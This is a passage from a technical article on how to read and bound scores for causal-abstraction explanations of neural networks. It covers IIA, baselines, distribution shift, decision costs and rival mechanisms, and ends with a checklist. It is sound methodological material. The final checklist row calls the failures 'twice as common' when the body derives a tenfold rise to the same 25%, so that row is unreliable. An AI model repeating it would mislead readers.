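How many inputs this leaves out depends on the task. The logic network was right 99.7% of the time and Gemma more than 98%, so this left out few inputs. BERT was right on only about 88% of the examples in the 2021 experiment. If the 383 examples are 38% of those it answered correctly, they are about 34% of all examples. Researchers who report a strength figure should therefore state whether it is a share of all inputs or only of those answered correctly.

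The network may also process the discarded inputs differently. It might make a mistake while following the proposed algorithm, for example by computing a AND b incorrectly and then combining the result with c as usual. Or it might not use the algorithm at all on those inputs. To tell which, we can compare the output after a swap with what the algorithm would give from the network's own wrong value. Muratore and Mathis found such a difference in their experiment, where swaps transferred wrong answers less reliably than correct ones. We can't tell from a bucket built only from correct answers whether the explanation helps us understand or predict the network's mistakes.

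## Deciding how much error an explanation can tolerate

Even an exactly known score doesn't tell us whether an explanation is good enough to use. That depends on what we gain from a right prediction and lose from a wrong one. Suppose acting on a correct prediction saves g minutes of work, acting on a wrong one costs ℓ minutes, and not acting changes nothing. If a fraction e of the predictions are wrong, acting on them saves time on average when

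(1 − e) g > e ℓ, which is the same as e < g / (g + ℓ)

With g = 1 and ℓ = 5, the tolerance is 16.7%, so the toy claim's 12.5% error is acceptable. Raising ℓ to 9 lowers the tolerance to 10%, which makes the same claim too inaccurate. With ℓ = 999, the tolerance is 0.1%.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave the measure of faithfulness open and suggest that some safety-relevant inputs may need perfect agreement between the algorithm and the network. A low average error is not enough where a single failure is unacceptable. Random testing can't establish perfect agreement, so that standard is realistic only where someone can check every input or prove the result.

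Uses also differ in what the explanation has to get right. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal standards for interpretability, suggests that steering a network may only require finding the block of directions that carries a group of related concepts, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires finding the individual direction.

The case for fixed standards is that studies are hard to compare when researchers each choose their own measure, and that researchers who choose after seeing their results can pick a flattering one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend one protocol for the whole field. Researchers would define the scope of the claim, choose baselines such as random directions, and repeat the analysis with different random seeds. They would then report five properties, whether or not the results are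 favourable: faithfulness of attributions, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Barez and colleagues admit that the protocol is resource-intensive, and that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis and will need calibrating against experience.

These positions are partly compatible, because researchers can agree on what to measure and report without agreeing on a pass mark. A common pass mark is useful for ranking methods on a benchmark, but passing it doesn't make an explanation safe to rely on for a particular use.

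### How a small error grows in use

The toy claim failed on 2.5% of swaps when c was 0 in only a tenth of the bases. It fails only when c is 0, so if someone applies the same claim to the same network where c is 0 in every base, the failure rate rises tenfold to 25%.

We can turn this into a general bound. Let P(x) be the probability of case x during testing, Q(x) its probability in use, and e(x) the error on it, which is never negative. If no case is more than w times as likely in use as it was in testing, then Q(x) ≤ w P(x) for every x, and

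Σ Q(x) e(x) ≤ w Σ P(x) e(x)

So the error in use is at most w times the measured error. In the example, w is 10, and the error reaches this bound because every failure is among the cases that became ten times as likely.

For swaps, each case is a pair of inputs, a base and a source, so w is the factor for the bases times the factor for the sources. Suppose the factor for the bases is 10, and every source also has a = 1, when only half of them did during testing. The factor for the sources is then 2, and w is 10 × 2 = 20. The claim now fails whenever b differs between base and source, which happens 50% of the time, 20 times the 2.5% failure rate in testing.

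We can use the bound to work out how many tests we need. To keep the error in use below 1% when w is 10, the measured error must be below 0.1%, and we need about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that it is. If w is 100, we need about 30,000.

The bound doesn't help when w is very large. In the MNIST experiment described earlier, a test that swaps all 256 units of a smaller network is 5^256 times as likely at a swap probability of 0.5 as at 0.1, so w is about 10^179. The high scores at 0.1 therefore gave no guarantee about scores at 0.5. For cases that testing left out entirely, w is infinite. Guarantees based on distance between environments can cover some of these cases, because they allow probability to move to new inputs near the tested ones.

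The bound can also be too pessimistic. If c is always 1 in use, w is 10/9 and the bound is 2.8%, even though the toy claim never fails. Knowing where the failures are, for example from Li and colleagues' buckets, gives a better estimate than w alone.

Errors also accumulate over repeated use. At an error rate of 2.5%, the chance of at least one wrong prediction passes 50% after 28 independent uses and reaches 92% after 100.

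### What an error costs when someone has to choose

Suppose we want the toy network to output 1, and we get a reward of 1 if it does. We can either set N1 to 1 with no penalty or set N3 to 1 with a penalty of 0.1.

| Action | Value according to H | Actual value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set N1 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Set N3 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first action ranks higher under the explanation but is actually worse by 0.15. The explanation's error is 0.25 for that action and 0 for the other, an average of 0.125. This average is misleading because we choose the highest-ranked action rather than a random one, and overestimating an action makes us more likely to choose it. In terms of the bound above, picking one of k equally weighted actions gives w = k, so an average error of 0.01 over 20 actions could mean an error of 0.2 for the action we pick.

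Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, studied this problem in general. In a multi-armed bandit, a person repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards are unknown. Here there are two models of the same bandit, one detailed and one simple, and two measures of error:

- the abstraction error, which is the largest distance, over all actions, between the translated reward distribution and the one the simple model predicts
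- the reward discrepancy, which is the largest distance between the reward distributions before and after translation

Both use the 2-Wasserstein distance because it limits how far apart two averages can be. If the two errors add up to E, the models' average rewards for an action differ by at most E.

The best action therefore stays the best under the simple model if E is at most half the gap between its value and the runner-up's. At worst, the simple model's value is E too low for the best action and E too high for the runner-up, which closes a gap of 2E. For the same reason, choosing the action with the highest value under the simple model loses at most 2E. In the toy example the gap is 0.15, so the tolerance is 0.075, and the actual error of 0.25 is too large. If setting N3 cost 0.9 instead of 0.1, its value would be 0.1, the gap would be 0.65, and the tolerance would be 0.325, so an error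 of 0.25 would do no harm.

Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues also prove that a simple model with an abstraction error of 0 can still prefer the worse option. Suppose outcomes are poor, fair or good, worth 0, 0.5 and 1. Treatment A has a good outcome 60% of the time and a poor one otherwise, for an average of 0.6. Treatment B's outcome is always fair, for an average of 0.5. A simple model that predicts exactly these outcomes but values "fair" at 0.9 has no abstraction error, yet it prefers B. Measuring the reward discrepancy, which is 0.4 here (0.9 − 0.5), would detect the problem.

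A safer way to use an imperfect model is to narrow the options with it. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first tries every action in the simple model, which takes less compute, and discards those whose average result is more than 2E below the best. The remaining actions are then tested in the detailed model. With the toy claim's E of 0.25, both actions remain, and testing them on the network would show that the second is better. The smaller the error, the more options we can discard without losing the best one.

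Dyer and colleagues tried this on simulated epidemics, choosing which community to lock down. Twenty runs of a coarse simulator followed by 100 of a detailed one gave better results than the detailed simulator alone, provided the cutoff was small. They acknowledge that E may be unknown in practice. If the estimate of E is too low, the cutoff can discard the best action without anyone noticing.

In longer tasks, the loss from using an abstraction can grow much faster than the abstraction's error. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) constructs a problem in which an abstraction merges two states with the same rewards but different best actions. An agent that can't distinguish the states chooses correctly half the time. If the states' transition probabilities differ by a small total η, the loss per episode is proportional to ηH², where H is the number of steps, so doubling the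 length of the task quadruples the loss. Experience doesn't help this agent because it never sees the distinction. An agent that sees the original states can learn to choose correctly, so its average loss shrinks.

These results come from other settings, but they apply to an explanation of a trained network if we know its error for each intervention that someone might choose, in units that matter to the decision. If each output has a value between 0 and 1, the share of cases where the explanation and the network disagree under an intervention is an upper limit on the error in that intervention's average value. An IIA averaged over all interventions limits the error for a single intervention only as far as the factor w allows.

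### What "explains 90%" is a percentage of

Papers often report that an explanation accounts for some percentage of a network's behaviour, or recovers some percentage of its loss. Loss is a number for how bad a network's answers are. The usual calculation is

share recovered = (loss at the zero point − loss with the explanation) / (loss at the zero point − the network's own loss)

Suppose the network's loss is 0.1 and it rises to 0.3 when an experimenter removes everything the explanation leaves out. If the zero point is guessing between two equally likely answers, with a loss of 0.69, the explanation recovers 66% of the gap between that loss and the network's. If the zero point is the network with all its activations set to 0, the loss might be 2.0, since a damaged network can give wrong answers high probability. The same explanation then recovers 89%, because a higher loss at the zero point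 raises the score of any imperfect explanation.

A zero point too close to the top is also a problem, because it turns small differences in score into large differences in percentage. If the top is 0.82 and the zero point is 0.80, a score of 0.81 becomes 50% and a score of 0.79 becomes −50%. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a case from one version of a task about coloured boxes, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored almost as well with an empty circuit as with the whole network. The gap between those two scores is the denominator of the percentage. Because it was nearly zero, the margin used to separate real differences from noise came out at about 122 percentage points.

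The values that replace the missing parts also matter, and none of the usual choices is safest for every task. Geng and colleagues paired each published circuit with altered versions of it. On the task of choosing the right name, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 33.9% of pairs with average values and 3.9% with zeros. On the task of completing a year, the figures were 1.7% with averages and 55.6% with zeros.

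Different tests of an explanation also count different things. Causal scrubbing, the resampling test from Redwood Research, replaces activations only in ways that the explanation predicts will make no difference. For the toy claim, N1 gets its value from a random input with the same P, N3 from a random input with the same c, and N2 from any input at all. The network then gives the right answer 87.5% of the time, but its average output stays at exactly 0.625, because the wrong 1s and the wrong 0s cancel. Here is the toy claim's score under several definitions:

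| What the percentage counts | What scores 0% | Toy claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swaps of P that agree | no agreement | 87.5% |
| Swaps of P that agree | a swap with no effect | 33.3% |
| Right answers after scrubbing | no right answers | 87.5% |
| Right answers after scrubbing | always answering 1 | 66.7% |
| Right answers after scrubbing | the answer to another random input | 73.3% |
| Average output after scrubbing | an average output of 0 | 100% |

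A second possible claim is that N2 plays the role of P and N1 is irrelevant. Because a and b have symmetrical roles in the network, this claim gets the same score as the first in every row. Yet the first claim implies that changing N2 has no effect, while the second implies that changing N2 changes P. Two explanations can therefore have identical percentages and contradict each other. The percentages also can't simply be added together. On the rescaled measure in the second row, N1 and N2 score a third each but 100% together, because the output depends on their combination.

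The tests can also disagree about whether an explanation is correct at all, since each accepts some explanations that another rejects:

- Interchange interventions usually compare only outputs. They can accept an algorithm with invented intermediate steps, as long as those steps never affect the answer. Méloux and colleagues make the related point that even a perfect IIA doesn't certify a causal abstraction, because intermediate variables may still disagree.
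- Causal scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out, and uses it only to choose source inputs. An "explanation" that copies the whole input from step to step allows no replacement that changes anything, so it always passes.
- A third kind of test, for locally consistent abstractions, checks each step of the algorithm separately. It can accept an explanation whose small errors build up. If a network doubles a number 20 times and the explanation is off by 0.001 in the first step, the only local error is 0.001, but the remaining 19 doublings turn it into an error of about 524 in the final answer.

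The strictest test isn't always the most useful, so an explanation need not always pass all three. An invented step may not matter for predicting outputs, but it will matter to someone who plans to edit that step.

### High scores for the wrong mechanism

So far, error has meant the gap between what an explanation predicts and what the network does in a test. Even if that gap is zero, the network may not use the mechanism the explanation describes.

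*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm can be matched perfectly with any network under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations, and that the activations in each layer can lead to every possible output. Roughly, the map can then work as a lookup table that identifies the inputs from their activations, computes the algorithm's answer, and supplies activations that produce it.

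This also happens in practice. On the task of completing sentences about John and Mary, flexible maps reached 100% IIA on language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. On the two-pairs task, learned rotations scored much better in the first layer than in the third, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

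The proof doesn't apply if only linear maps are allowed, but that restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues consider this assumption too restrictive and would rather test each proposed encoding by experiment. The Pythia results suggest a partial solution, since the map needed for a perfect score became simpler during training. A high score with a simple map is therefore better evidence than the same score with a complex one, though nobody has a principled way to weigh a higher score against a simpler map.

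The other cause is that several algorithms may fit the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for a correct interpretation. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate, so accuracy is little help in identifying which algorithm a network uses.

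The similarity of the networks' internal activations could still distinguish them. The measure used is close to 1 when similarity can't separate two groups of networks, and close to 0 when it separates them completely. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method shows whether two networks work alike, but it doesn't identify the algorithm they share.

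Claims in published papers often go further than such evidence allows. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the experiments showed. A common example is calling a set of components "the" circuit for a behaviour after showing that changing them changes the behaviour, even though changing other components might change it too.

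### Partial explanations that predict new behaviour

An explanation can arguably be useful without being complete or even unique. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether known mechanisms can predict when a language model will be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. In one task, the model must judge whether an item's price falls between two limits. The unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign, which shouldn't matter but makes the model less accurate.

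Their best method starts from a location, found with learned rotations, that holds a key variable on ordinary inputs. It copies the activations there from a new input into several old inputs that the model answered correctly. If the model then repeats the answer it gave to the new input, the variable is probably playing its usual role, and the method predicts that the answer is right. Across five tasks, including some whose mechanism is only partly known, the method improved the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by 13.84% over earlier methods.

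*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges an explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps an observer predict a model's answers. The observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and predicts its answer to a related question. The paper reports that language models' explanations of their own answers do make these predictions more accurate. These explanations are in words, so the result doesn't validate any causal abstraction, but the same test would work for one.

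Accurate prediction on new inputs is good evidence for an explanation that will be used for prediction, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the network. H predicts the toy network's output on all eight inputs even though the claim about N1 is wrong, so someone planning to edit N1 wouldn't discover the error by checking those predictions. Joshi and colleagues similarly object to judging interpretability only by success on practical test tasks. Such success carries over to the real task only if the test rules out other mechanisms that would pass it but fail in use. Huang and colleagues' method partly answers this objection, because it intervenes on the located variable and they tested it on inputs unlike those used to find the variable. However, it predicts only whether the model's answer will be right, not which wrong answer the model will give.

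### A checklist for a reported score

A reader can put the following questions to any score. The second column answers them for the toy claim's 87.5%.

| Question | Toy claim |
| --- | --- |
| What exactly is the claim, including the parts it leaves out? | N1 plays the role of P, and N2 is irrelevant |
| What is the percentage of, and what would score 0%? | All 64 swaps of P; 0% means that none agree |
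| What would a swap with no effect score? | 81.25% |
| Which variable, intervention or group of inputs does worst? | Setting N1 to 1 when b = c = 0, which is always wrong |
| How many independent tests were there, and who decided when to stop? | Every possible swap, so there is no sampling error |
| Which inputs did the researchers drop before testing? | None |
| How freely could they choose the alignment, and what does the same search score on an untrained network? | One unit chosen by hand, with no search |
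| How do rival explanations score on the same tests? | N2 alone also scores 87.5%; N1 and N2 together score 100% |
| How much more common could the failures be in use? | Twice as common if c is always 0, for an error of 25% |
| What does a wrong prediction cost? | At 12.5% error, acting pays only if a mistake costs less than 7 times what a success gains; at 25%, less than 3 times |
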